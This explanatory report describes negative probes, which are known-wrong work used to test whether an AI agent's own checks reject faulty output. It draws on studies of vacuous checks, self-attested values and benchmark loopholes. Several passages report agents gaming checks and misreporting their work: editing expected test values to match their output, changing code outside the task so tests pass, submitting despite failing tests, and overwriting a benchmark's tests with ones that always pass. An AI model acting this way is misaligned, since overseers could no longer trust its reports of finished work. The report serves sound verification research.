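# Negative probes: testing an AI agent's own measure of success with work known to be wrong

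## What is a negative probe?

A negative probe is a piece of work known to be wrong that someone puts through a test, metric or checklist to find out whether the check rejects it. Negative probes are particularly useful with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and reading the results. An agent often also writes the check that decides when its task is done. If that check passes work with an obvious fault, a pass on the agent's real work is poor evidence that the work is right.

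### From task to verdict

In the simplest arrangement, an *orchestrator*, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, assigns a task to a *worker*, the AI agent that does it. When the worker reports that it has finished, a check returns a pass or a fail. On a pass, the orchestrator marks the step complete and starts the next one, which builds on whatever the worker left behind. The check is a *proxy measure*, or *proxy*, meaning a test, metric, checklist or judge (often a second model that reads the work) whose result is taken to show whether the worker did the task.

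Many systems lack even a proxy. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on what should entitle an agent system to call a step finished, observes that in the most widely used agent frameworks a step ends when the agent declares it finished in its own output. It cites a harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) that DeepSeek published in August 2026. The harness's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and defers an independent evaluator to later work. A proxy is better than this because a pass at least depends on something that somebody ran.

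Often, though, a proxy is *worker-authored*, meaning that the agent that wrote it is also the agent whose work it measures. This happens mainly because most real tasks arrive without a test. A person who wants a spreadsheet cleaned up rarely attaches a program that can tell a good clean-up from a bad one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents generate such programs. They report in *Veritas* that most tasks collected from real-world use come without a verifier (a proxy in the form of a program that returns PASS or FAIL), and that writing one by hand is slow and expensive. Human review of existing tests is expensive too. They cite SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, where 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks and the screening removed 68.3% of them. The worker already has the task text, the files and the means to run code, so it can write a test in the same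 session with almost no extra effort. If it has misread the task, the test can contain the same mistake.

### The customer file

Suppose a company has a customer file of 10,000 rows, of which 600 are duplicates, meaning extra rows for customers who already have one. The worker must keep one row per customer, with that customer's latest address, so a correct output has 9,400 rows. The worker writes a script, runs it, and writes a proxy that checks that no email address occurs twice in the output. The check is sensible, because the company complained about duplicates and a repeated email address is the usual sign of one. The output passes, and the orchestrator moves on to the next step, such as a mailing to all customers.

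An empty file passes the same proxy because it contains no email addresses and therefore no duplicates, even though all 9,400 customers are missing.

That single probe shows that nobody can trust the proxy as it stands. The orchestrator infers from "the output passed" that "the worker did the task", and this inference has to hold for any output that passes. The probe passes, yet it fails the task about as badly as a file can. So a pass on the worker's real output shows only that no email address repeats in it, which would be equally true of a file with 9,400 good rows, a dozen rows, or none. The worker's file may still be perfect, but the orchestrator can't tell that from the proxy.

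The fault in this proxy is common. A *vacuous check* passes when the thing it should examine is absent, so, as Bhardwaj and colleagues note, a worker can satisfy it on the first attempt by deleting the file. They had shipped a check similar to the customer-file proxy themselves. In one of their bookkeeping tasks, the worker had to repair a set of transactions that did not reconcile, and the check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but no check enforced this. Reading the check line by line does not help much, since both conditions are correct requirements. The problem is that a statement about every item in a collection is true when the collection has no items.

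The word "vacuous" comes from hardware design, where engineers use software to test whether a circuit satisfies a logical formula. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, cites an IBM report that typically 20% of formulas in first verification runs were trivially true, and that this always pointed to a real problem.

A *self-attested check* fails differently, because it relies on a value supplied by the party whose work is being checked. Suppose the worker's script prints a line saying that it removed 600 duplicates, and the proxy reads that line and compares the number with 600. The value is present and the comparison is exact, but the worker chose the number. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a subtler case in their own engine, which required every passing verdict to carry a non-empty reason. The code tested for emptiness by calling a function that belonged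 to the reason itself, so an empty reason with a doctored version of that function passed. Requiring the file to be non-empty would fix many vacuous checks but not a self-attested check. The fix is to compute the value independently, in this example by counting the rows in the customer file.

### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of known work

A proxy makes a *false accept* when it passes wrong work and a *false reject* when it fails right work. Bhardwaj and colleagues write the two rates as conditional probabilities:

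α = P(pass | the work is wrong)

β = P(fail | the work is right)

If someone submits 20 wrong customer files and the proxy passes 3 of them, the false-accept rate (α) on that sample is 3/20, or 15%. Neither this rate nor the false-reject rate (β) means much alone. A proxy that fails everything has α = 0 and β = 1, and one that passes everything has α = 1 and β = 0. Both are useless, and in both cases α + β = 1. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents write verifiers, therefore uses a score equivalent to 100 × (1 − α − β), with the rates averaged over tasks. A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a faultless one scores 100.

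Negative probes test only α, so a proxy that rejects everything would pass all of them. They also need a *positive control*, which is work known to be right, submitted to a proxy that ought to accept it. In the customer file, for example, if a married couple share one email address, they are still two customers, and a correct file keeps both rows. The proxy "no email address occurs twice" would reject that file, and no number of wrong files would reveal the mistake. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a positive control called an "achievability probe", which solves each case exactly as the specification instructs and checks whether the resulting error meets the verifier's threshold. The probe found thresholds that could not be met.

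The empty file is a crude probe, and many useful probes are much closer to correct work. A *mutant* is a copy of correct work with one deliberate fault, such as a customer file in which one customer has an old address. Because only that fault separates the mutant from work that should pass, a false accept reveals a specific gap in the proxy. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) uses this design to test a program that verifies bundles of evidence about messages between agents. Each wrong bundle is a valid one with one targeted change, and the designers state in advance which of the verifier's checks should fail first.

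A probe must be known to be wrong from the task itself, before the proxy runs. Yin and colleagues label each case PASS or FAIL from the task's requirements and the change they made to the solution, and only then run a verifier on it. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise determine the label from the edit. If testers instead drop doubtful cases that the proxy accepts, on the theory that the faults must have been harmless, they throw out exactly the false accepts and will measure α = 0 for any proxy.

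A worker can probe its own proxy. The agents in VerifierBench may do this by writing candidate solutions, some meant to be right and some meant to be wrong, and trying their draft verifier on them. But a worker that never thought of an empty file won't guard against one or test its proxy with one. A *held-out probe* addresses this problem because the worker does not see it while writing or repairing the proxy. Yin and colleagues withhold 4,993 cases from the agents, of which 3,427 are wrong and 1,566 are right.

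### What is under test

A negative probe tests the proxy rather than the worker's product. Most effort in agent verification goes into checking the product. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of organising that check, from an opening instruction to test the output to a separate critic model that examines the finished product and sends back its findings. All of them look for faults in the work so that the worker can fix them. Someone can run a negative probe as soon as the proxy exists, even before the worker has begun the task, and the result will be the same whether the worker goes on to do the job well or badly. For the same reason, a proxy's rejection of the empty file does not show whether the worker's own file is any good.

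A negative probe is different from what software testers call a "negative test", which feeds a program bad input to see whether the program handles it correctly. Suppose the worker's task is to write the part of a sign-up form that validates email addresses. A good proxy for this task will include a negative test that gives the worker's validator an address with no @ sign and expects an error message. A negative probe tests the proxy itself by replacing the worker's validator with one that is wrong, such as one that accepts whatever the user types. The proxy should fail this validator.

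### Origins and other names

Experimenters were using the same idea, called a negative control, long before AI agents existed. For example, a laboratory that tests patients' samples for a virus also runs plain water through the same procedure to check the procedure itself. If the water tests positive, the laboratory can't trust that day's other positive results.

A version of this reached programming at the start of the 1970s, when Gerald Weinberg proposed in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* that recorded errors be planted in a program. Counting how many the programmer found would help estimate how many unplanted errors were being missed. He borrowed the scheme from SAGE, an American air-defence system whose operators watched radar screens for hours for aircraft that almost never came. Artificial aircraft on the screen kept the operators alert and provided a running measure of their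 performance.

The closest precursor to the negative probe is *mutation testing*, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971 and which Richard DeMillo, Lipton and Frederick Sayward set out in a 1978 paper, "Hints on Test Data Selection". The tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as an "and" turned into an "or", and runs the program's test suite on every copy. The suite is graded by its mutation score, the proportion of altered copies it catches. The method rests on the conjecture that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones too, as summarised in Cummings (2019), *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on mutation testing, but note that they frequently alter something other than a program, such as a contract clause, a list of software dependencies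 or a clinical note.

Programmers also have a habit of running a new test before writing the code it is meant to check, to see it fail. A test that passes before the code exists is faulty. Hill similarly asks whether anyone has ever seen each of a finished verifier's checks reject a submission. To find out, Hill deleted the statements that reject submissions, one at a time, and looked at whether any test failed.

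"Negative probe" is not a standard term. Yin and colleagues write about negative cases, which they divide into ordinary errors and attacks, meaning submissions built to exploit gaps in a check. Hill's term is tampered bundles, the paper on agent messaging has negative-evidence cases, and Bhardwaj and colleagues call theirs mutants. The closest wording is in *Veritas*, where Zhang and colleagues test newly written verifiers on "a candidate known to be wrong", such as the state of the files before any work is done. For one of their benchmarks, though, they check only that the verifier's file exists and loads. A verifier that accepts the wrong candidate is labelled "no signal", and the agent then has one chance to write a better one. Zhang and colleagues use "probe" for the whole procedure, which also checks for crashes, while in this report it means the wrong work itself.

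## Why can a worker's own measure mislead?

Tests that an agent writes for its own work let many wrong results through, though the proportion varies widely between models. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this proportion for Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 (OpenAI), Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) and GLM-5.2 (Z.ai). Each model wrote eight test suites for a change to a software project, working only from the change's written specification. Cuadron and Gupta then ran the suites on the human developers' correct version of the change and on wrong versions that the same model had produced.

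| Model | Wrong versions failed (1 − α) | 95% interval | Projects with a wrong version | Correct human version passed (1 − β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.0% | 1.0–28.9% | 7 | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 50.8% | 23.3–78.3% | 10 | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 42.5–92.7% | 8 | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 67.0–97.5% | 20 | 42.2% |

The intervals for wrong versions are wide because the figures come from very few projects. These figures also have to be read alongside the last column. GLM-5.2's suites rejected most of the wrong versions, but they also rejected the correct version more than half the time, so part of their success comes from rejecting most things. The sum α + β is 1 for a proxy that always gives the same verdict, and lower is better. It is about 0.74 for GLM-5.2, 0.96 for Kimi K3, 1.19 for GPT-5.6 and 1.31 for Claude Fable 5. These sums are rough because the two rates come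 from different sets of projects, but only GLM-5.2's suites seem clearly better than a fixed verdict.

A worker's own measure can pass wrong work in at least five ways. The worker may misread the task and test for the wrong thing, write a check that an empty output satisfies, rely on a value it supplied itself, test only the easy cases, or keep changing the output or the check until the two agree. None of these requires an intent to deceive, though a deceptive worker could use any of them.

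### The same misreading in the work and in the check

In the customer file, the worker had to keep each customer's latest address. Suppose the file has a date column and its rows are in no particular order, but the worker takes "latest" to mean the address in the customer's last row. Its script keeps the last row for each customer. Its test looks up the same rows and compares the addresses, and all 9,400 agree. The test covers every customer and would catch a slip in the script, such as keeping the first row by accident. It can't catch the misreading of "latest", because the worker derived the expected addresses from that same misreading.

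Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, looked for this and other faults in the checks that agents ran on their own programs. The programs were for finite element analysis, which predicts how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. Six models attempted each of 17 tasks five times in each of two harnesses, both of which let the agent run, test and revise its code before submitting. An independent benchmark then compared the submitted program's outputs with reference outputs. Of the 1,020 trials, 926 ended in a submission, and 249 of those submissions were wrong.

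Three language models read the record of each of the 249 trials and classified what had gone wrong with the agent's checking. A trial could receive several labels. The models disagreed about 145 trials, and a fourth model then decided those. Because of this disagreement, the percentages are approximate. They also don't show how often agents' checks go wrong overall, because the study classified only failures.

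In 71 of the 249 trials (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. For example, Kimi K3 had to compute the stress in a metal that becomes harder to deform once it has begun to deform permanently. It misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

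Preventing the worker from editing the check does not necessarily solve this. Bhardwaj and colleagues built an engine that does so, but they point out that the worker and the check may still make the same mistakes. If one model wrote the check last week and does the work today, it may well interpret the task the same way both times.

A study by Cuadron and Gupta offers some indirect evidence that a worker's own measure can mislead. Ten models reviewed finished implementations without knowing who had written them, and they could write and run tests during the review. The three GPT reviewers each accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only between 37% and 52% of other models' wrong implementations. They were also more likely to accept their own correct implementations, so the pattern doesn't show a blind spot for errors in particular. It is what one would expect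 if a reviewer tends to agree with its own reading of a specification, right or wrong. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference between their own work and other models' work.

If shared misreadings cause many of the errors, a second agent that reads the task for itself should help. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with a coder and a tester. The tester received the task and a compiled copy of the program, so it could run the program but not read its source. Only the tester could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. However, the solo figures come from a single response in which the model could not run anything, so some of the gain may come from running and revising the code rather than from the second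 reader. Of the pair's 85 submissions, 6 were wrong even though the tester had approved them.

### A check that passes on nothing

The vacuous check on the customer file is easy to fix by requiring the output to have about the expected number of rows. A vacuous check is much harder to spot when the file is full but the check fails to find anything in it to test.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had shipped a check of this sort. Its purpose was to catch invented legal citations, for which courts have penalised a growing number of lawyers. A citation such as "500 F.3d 100" gives a volume, the abbreviated name of a reporter (a published series of court decisions) and a page. The check worked in four steps:

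1. It read a reference file of known reporters.
2. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in that file.
3. It searched the document for text that matched the pattern.
4. It looked up each match in the reference file and failed the document if a match was not valid.

The citation check passed the invented case *Smith v. Jones*, 500 F.3d 100. It searched only for the reporter abbreviations in its reference file, which did not include F.3d, so it found no citations and therefore no invalid ones. An invented citation is also more likely than a real one to name a reporter missing from the file, so the check was weakest on the documents it was meant to catch.

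Requiring a non-empty document would not have caught the fault, since the document was not empty. Reading the code carefully would not have helped either, because each of the four steps is reasonable. According to the documentation, the check flagged any citation that was not a real case. A reader would find the fault only by comparing that claim with how the pattern is built. A single document with one made-up citation revealed it immediately.

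Changing the check to fail every citation to an unlisted reporter would make it reject real cases, because no reference file is complete. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat their lists as a minimum because a name's absence from the list does not prove that the thing does not exist.

They found that vacuous checks were common in their own code. Their catalogue contained 69 loops, each consisting of a worker, a check and a limit on attempts. They tested 57 of the loops and found 47 vacuous checks, all in code that had already passed review. This count comes from one team's catalogue, so it can't be read as a rate for agents in general. The workers had not written these checks and could not edit them, so a check can evidently be vacuous even when the worker isn't grading itself. A worker writing a quick test at the end of a long session is unlikely to be more careful than people who study verification.

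The same team searched its own test suite and found 14 more tests with the fault. Three of them checked security, and they still passed after the team replaced the step that registers the agent's tools with code that did nothing. The fault took two forms. Some tests made an assertion about each item in a collection, so they asserted nothing when the collection was empty. Others gathered the bad items from a collection into a list and asserted that the list was empty. That assertion always runs, but it also passes when the collection is empty. The team's first tool for finding such tests recognised only one of the two forms.

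A check can also be so loose that it catches almost nothing. In one of the finite element trials, GPT-5.6 Luna had to compute how far a structure moves under a changing load. Its test allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The program Luna submitted failed all six of the benchmark's checks. Hamdi and colleagues found tests too permissive to detect meaningful errors in only 11 of the 249 failed trials (4.4%), which suggests that agents writing numerical tests mostly avoid this mistake.

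### A value that the worker supplied

Bhardwaj and colleagues define self-attestation formally. A check on a subject s extracts a value f(s) and applies a criterion Q to it. The check is self-attested if s can set f(s) whether or not it has the property that Q is supposed to test. A subject without the property can therefore pass the check by supplying a value that satisfies Q.

The proof takes one line, but in practice it is hard to notice that the worker controls f(s), because in code a call that fetches a value from the worker looks just like one that measures the value independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues audited their release using agents that had not written the code, and found three checks with this problem in parts of the system that shared no code. One was the rule about non-empty reasons. Another tested a platform's installation policy but queried a stand-in for the platform.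 The third recorded which check had run, but relied on the check itself for that information.

SimpleAgent, one of the harnesses in the finite element study, has a rule that fits this definition, although Hamdi and colleagues don't describe it in these terms. It accepts a submission only if the agent has run some Python code and the latest run ended with exit code 0, the signal that a program finished without an error. An agent that has written good tests can't submit while they are failing. But the agent chooses which code to run, and the harness would accept a submission after a one-line program that prints "done", because that program ends with exit code 0.

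Nothing in the study suggests that agents exploited this on purpose. But the same rule let through a more ordinary mistake, because it does not require the agent to submit the program it last ran. In 15 of the 249 failed trials, the agent changed its program after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked. Fourteen of these trials used SimpleAgent. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna changed the formula for permanent deformation after its tests had passed, and the new program reported a negative total for a quantity that can only accumulate.

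An honest worker can also supply a wrong value. The customer-file script might report 600 because it marked 600 rows for removal, even though a later step failed to delete them. The worker believes the number is correct, and a proxy that reads it will contain the same error.

### Only the easy cases

By far the most common weaknesses in the finite element study were gaps in what the agents tested. In 182 of the 249 failed trials (73.1%), the agent left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. In 175 (70.3%), it treated general properties as enough evidence that its numbers were right. Both weaknesses occurred in 137 trials.

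One task was to simulate a vibrating solid. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a cube with sides of length one, lined up with the coordinate axes. The geometry of such a cube is the same everywhere, so a program that mishandles irregular pieces can still get the right answer. The program passed these tests but failed when the benchmark gave it a distorted mesh. GLM-5.2 failed the same case after confirming, among other things, that a certain matrix was symmetric. A correct program produces a symmetric matrix, but so do many incorrect ones. Like the customer-file proxy, this check can pass when the work is wrong.

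A program can be very accurate on one case and still be wrong on others. In one trial, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the code and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable compared its first program with a known exact solution for a block that deforms evenly, and the two differed by at most about 0.000000000014. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. After one correction, 4 still failed. Further tests showed that when the whole boundary moved by the same amount, a point inside the block did not move with it. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. Its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests so far and then the benchmark.

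These are individual cases, and the agents in them had failed by definition. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured coverage on a larger scale in *TestSuiteBench*. They prepared a detailed specification for each of 165 open-source command-line programs, with a median length of about 5,600 words. They also prepared an average of 74 mutants per program, each of which broke a single requirement. An agent had to write a full test suite from the specification. Its score was the share of mutants caught by the tests that passed on the correct program. A reference suite caught every mutant, so a score of 100% was possible.

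Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 55.5%, so its suites passed 44.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra scored 50.1%. The other four agents scored below 40%, with GPT-5.6 Luna lowest at 19.3%.

Misreading the specifications can't explain much of this. When Opus 5 and Astra built the programs from the same specifications, their versions passed about 92% and 93% of the reference tests. Of the tests they wrote, 96% and 94% were valid, meaning the correct program passed them. Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program while it wrote its tests, which should have settled any doubt about what the program was supposed to do. The share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

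The agents' suites had too few tests and too little variety. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contained, and agents often tested a feature once, in its simplest form. One program in the benchmark searches code for a pattern and accepts several file paths at once, and one mutant of it ignored the second path. Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the mutant, while Sol tested it with one file and missed it. Opus missed a different mutant, which generated a setup script for the wrong command-line shell. Its test requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the expected commands.

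Adding more agents helps only a little. The test suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together caught 59% of the mutants, while Opus's suite alone caught 54% on the same count, so the three agents largely overlooked the same requirements.

The quality of the task description matters much more. For 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol that documentation instead of their own specification, and its score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Few workers receive a task description as complete as the ones in this benchmark, so the main results may overstate the agents' ability. But the mutants are spread evenly across requirements and need not resemble the mistakes agents actually make, and no agent was testing a program it had written. A score of 55.5% therefore can't be converted directly into a false-accept rate for a worker that checks its own output.

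The agents could have discovered some of these gaps by running their suites on deliberately broken programs. Nobody had told them to, but Opus 5 appears to have done so for 33 of the 165 programs. Opus 5 also had the highest score, but this is weak evidence that the practice raised its score, because Sol made no broken programs and still scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which made them for four of the programs.

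A worker's tests also leave a gap in coverage when they check only the new part of its output and not what was there before. In their main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents chains of 20 successive requests drawn from the histories of 140 software projects. Each request began in a new conversation, on the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests graded the result without informing the agent. In 38.5% of the chains that went wrong, the new feature at the first failure passed all its hidden tests and only earlier behaviour broke, so a check confined to the new request would have passed that work.

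In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are labels that a programmer can attach to a function. These turned the function into a command, and each worked when used alone. The next request was to make them work together. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were recent and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer worked alone, tested the combination, ran the project's visible tests and submitted. The hidden test of the combination passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed.

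### Revising until the check passes

Suppose the worker expects the cleaned customer file to have 9,400 rows but finds 9,412, because twelve duplicates have misspelt email addresses. It could find and remove those duplicates, delete twelve rows that look doubtful, or decide that its expectation was wrong and change the number in the test to 9,412. The check passes in all three cases, so the orchestrator can't tell which one happened.

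Repeated attempts alone make a false accept more likely. Suppose a worker can't do a task, so that every attempt is wrong, and the proxy passes wrong work with probability α = 0.1. If the worker may try ten times and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A proxy that passes one wrong result in ten will then pass this worker's output about two times in three. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise note that the chance of a false accept compounds when a system allows retries against the same check. Real attempts are not independent, because the worker reads the failure message and edits whatever the check flagged. These edits improve the work if the check measures what the task requires, but move it further from the task if the check measures something else.

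Cuadron and Gupta traced a case where two of a project's tests were out of date. In a small Python project, Claude Fable 5 had followed two requests to write certain names without a colon after them, but two old tests still passed only if the colon was there. The agent was later asked only to add a function for lists. It added the function, ran the project's tests, saw the two failures and confirmed that they predated its change. It then put the colon back, outside the part of the code it had been working on, to make every test pass. It reported that all 87 tests passed, but two hidden tests from the earlier requests failed.

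The worker had not written those tests, so this is a case of revising work to suit a visible check, regardless of who wrote the check. It also shows that the behaviour has little to do with deceit, since the agent noted that the failures lay outside its task, fixed them anyway and reported the result openly. The request did not make the damage unavoidable, because the nine other models all completed the request on their first attempts.

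Agents also sometimes respond to a discrepancy by changing their test, or their interpretation of the result, instead of correcting the program. Hamdi and colleagues found this in 30 of the 249 failed trials (12.0%). In one of these trials, Kimi K3 had a test with the correct expected stress, but its program produced a different value. Kimi K3 replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program's output. The revised tests passed, but the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

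A worker that revises its test to match its output may not be cheating. The classification does not record motives, and the worker may have believed the test was wrong. It wrote both the test and the program, so when they disagree it has no outside source to check them against. Sometimes the test is wrong. The suites in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment failed correct code between 44% and 70% of the time, and a worker that never doubted its own tests would ruin a good deal of correct work. A rule against editing tests would prevent workers from fixing such errors. But the revised test is worthless as evidence because the worker took the expected value from the output being tested, so the test will pass whether or not that output is correct.

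A worker can also submit work despite a failing test. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 submissions that the agents had reported as finished but that failed the hidden tests. In at least 43 of them (14.3%), one of the failed hidden tests had already failed in the agent's own run and was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

### Do a worker's own tests help?

Letting an agent run and revise its code appears to improve the result. In the finite element study, all six models were more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts when they could do this in SimpleAgent than when they had to answer in one go. DeepSeek V4 Flash doubled its rate of correct programs, from 32.9% to 65.9%. But the chance that all three attempts would succeed rose for only four of the six models, and for GPT-5.6 Luna it stayed at about 38%. The study can't separate the effect of the agents' tests from that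 of simply running the program and seeing it crash.

A passing test run may be only a weak sign that the finished work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta examined 55,487 submissions by ten models. The agents had run tests before 97% of them. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. These figures imply a failure rate of roughly 9% for submissions without a prior passing run, which is a very small difference. Of the submissions that failed, 59% followed a passing run.

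These results are compatible because an agent that runs its tests repairs most of the faults they can detect before it submits. The faults that remain are largely ones the tests could never detect, so a passing run does not distinguish a submission that has them from one that doesn't.

Two features of the data limit this conclusion. First, the tests that passed were often the project's existing tests, not ones the agent had written. In a smaller sample of submissions by five models, this was true of half the cases in which a wrong submission followed a passing run and a claim of success. Second, agents may test more when a request is hard. In the same sample, they had written test files in 21.7% of the wrong submissions and 10.0% of the correct ones, but writing tests is unlikely to have caused the mistakes.

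## How is a negative probe built?

A tester builds a negative probe from the task's requirements, because work is wrong only if it breaks one of them. The procedure has six steps:

1. List what the task requires, including anything the task text takes for granted, such as keeping every customer in the file.
2. For each requirement, make a piece of work that breaks it and meets all the others.
3. Write down which requirement the work breaks, and how, before running the proxy.
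4. Run the proxy on the work.
5. If the proxy rejects the work, check that it did so for the reason written down.
6. Run the proxy on positive controls too.

Each probe should break only one requirement. Suppose a customer file contains both duplicates and old addresses. A proxy that checks only for duplicates will reject the file, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it also checks for old addresses.

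### Probing the customer file

The worker's proxy checks only for repeated email addresses. The table shows its verdicts on five negative probes and two positive controls. The last column shows the verdicts of a repaired proxy, which also reads the company's file. The repaired proxy requires every email address in that file to appear exactly once in the output, with its newest row.

| File submitted | What is wrong with it | Worker's proxy | Repaired proxy |
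|---|---|---|---|
| The company's file, untouched | 600 duplicates remain | Fail | Fail |
| An empty file | All 9,400 customers are missing | Pass | Fail |
| Correct output with 500 customers deleted | 500 customers are missing | Pass | Fail |
| One row per customer, with the oldest address | Customers who moved have an old address | Pass | Fail |
| A correct clean-up of last month's file | New customers and recent moves are missing | Pass | Fail |
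| Correct output with the rows in another order | Nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Correct output for a test file in which a married couple share an email address | Nothing | Fail | Fail |

The worker's proxy catches only the untouched file, which has the only fault the worker had in mind. The other four wrong files pass because the proxy never compares the output with the input. The repaired proxy makes this comparison and rejects all five. But whoever wrote the repair had seen these files, so the rerun shows only that the repair works on them.

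The reordered file confirms that the repaired proxy doesn't require one particular order, which was never part of the task. The married couple reveal a fault that the repair didn't fix. Both versions of the proxy treat an email address as unique to one customer, so both reject a correct file. The proxy should use customer numbers instead if the company's file has them. Otherwise, someone has to ask the company how to tell two customers apart.

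### Kinds of probe, from cheap to costly

**The untouched starting state** takes no effort to build, because it exists before anyone starts work. If a proxy passes it, a worker could pass by doing nothing. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses this probe in a system where a model reads a bug report and writes tests for the bug. The system keeps a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. A broken test also fails there, so the system discards tests that time out or contain a syntax error. It does not automatically discard a test that fails while importing a module, because a broken import may be the bug. A model then compares each failure with the symptom in the report and demotes tests that failed for some other reason.

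The tester can run the same probe after the repair by undoing the repair. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *verify-tests-fail-without-fix* (2026), a security audit of an add-on for coding agents, describes a script that reverts the repaired files, checks that the tests fail, and then restores the files.

This rule is useful and takes little effort to apply, but a poor proxy can satisfy it. The worker's proxy for the customer file, for example, rejects the untouched file but passes an empty one. Sengupta's results also don't show how much the rule helps, because they come from single runs of a package of mechanisms that included it. On 52 software repairs, the package raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

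Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that some well-known benchmarks fail this probe. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from the customers of an airline or a shop, and a program checks the result. An agent that did nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% of airline tasks passed by an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The do-nothing agent succeeded on requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, as does ignoring the customer. An agent that also copied the whole database into its reply would pass another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because their checks only search the reply for certain text.

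The problem persists in the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 24 in which the correct solution changes nothing in the database. An agent that did nothing earned full marks on 23 of them. Comparing databases cannot fix this, so the proxy would have to check what the agent told the customer.

**An empty output** is almost as easy to make, and it tests what the proxy does when there is nothing to examine. Yin and colleagues excluded three SWE-bench tasks from their benchmark because the official check had errors. It parsed some test logs incorrectly and gave full marks when it had counted no tests, so a submission that changed nothing could pass.

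**Work cut short** is made by removing part of a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues did this with DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, removing one block of changes at a time from each correct solution. They considered the benchmark's hand-written checks the strongest they examined, but on 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution still received full marks.

**Work with one requirement broken** takes more thought to build, because the tester has to understand the requirement, but it can expose gaps that simpler probes miss. On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the official check rejected an agent that did nothing, yet it accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly changed value. On average, it rejected only 53% of these flawed solutions on those tasks.

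In one banking task, a customer asks whether she qualifies for a refund of her annual fee, and the agent must first verify her identity. Zhang and colleagues took a successful conversation and deleted the call that records the verification, along with its result. They left everything else in place, including the date of birth the customer gave when asked. One generated verifier accepted this version because the conversation contained a date of birth and a request for it. Another rejected it because the database had no new verification record.

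**Hollow work** has the right form but does nothing useful. In one scientific task, an agent has to write a program that uses ultrasonic signals to locate damage on a square plate 40 cm wide. The task supplies a placeholder program that always answers with the centre of the plate. One generated verifier checked only that the answer was a valid point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. Veritas's verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points, each 5.7 cm from the centre, and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the imitated damage. The placeholder failed at the first point, and the correct program passed.

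Checks written by experts can have the same weakness. In another benchmark that Zhang and colleagues audited, a check on a data-processing task compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

**A plausible wrong attempt by another agent** takes a full attempt at the task to produce, plus time to work out what went wrong. Such attempts contain mistakes a tester might never think to make. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, recommends turning the log of an agent's failed attempt into an alternative solution and stepping through it. Because nobody planted the fault, someone has to compare the attempt with the task's requirements and decide that it is wrong before running the proxy.

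**A shortcut** satisfies the proxy without doing the task, and finding one usually requires studying how the proxy works. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the archived files without the password, replace each test with one that always passes, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

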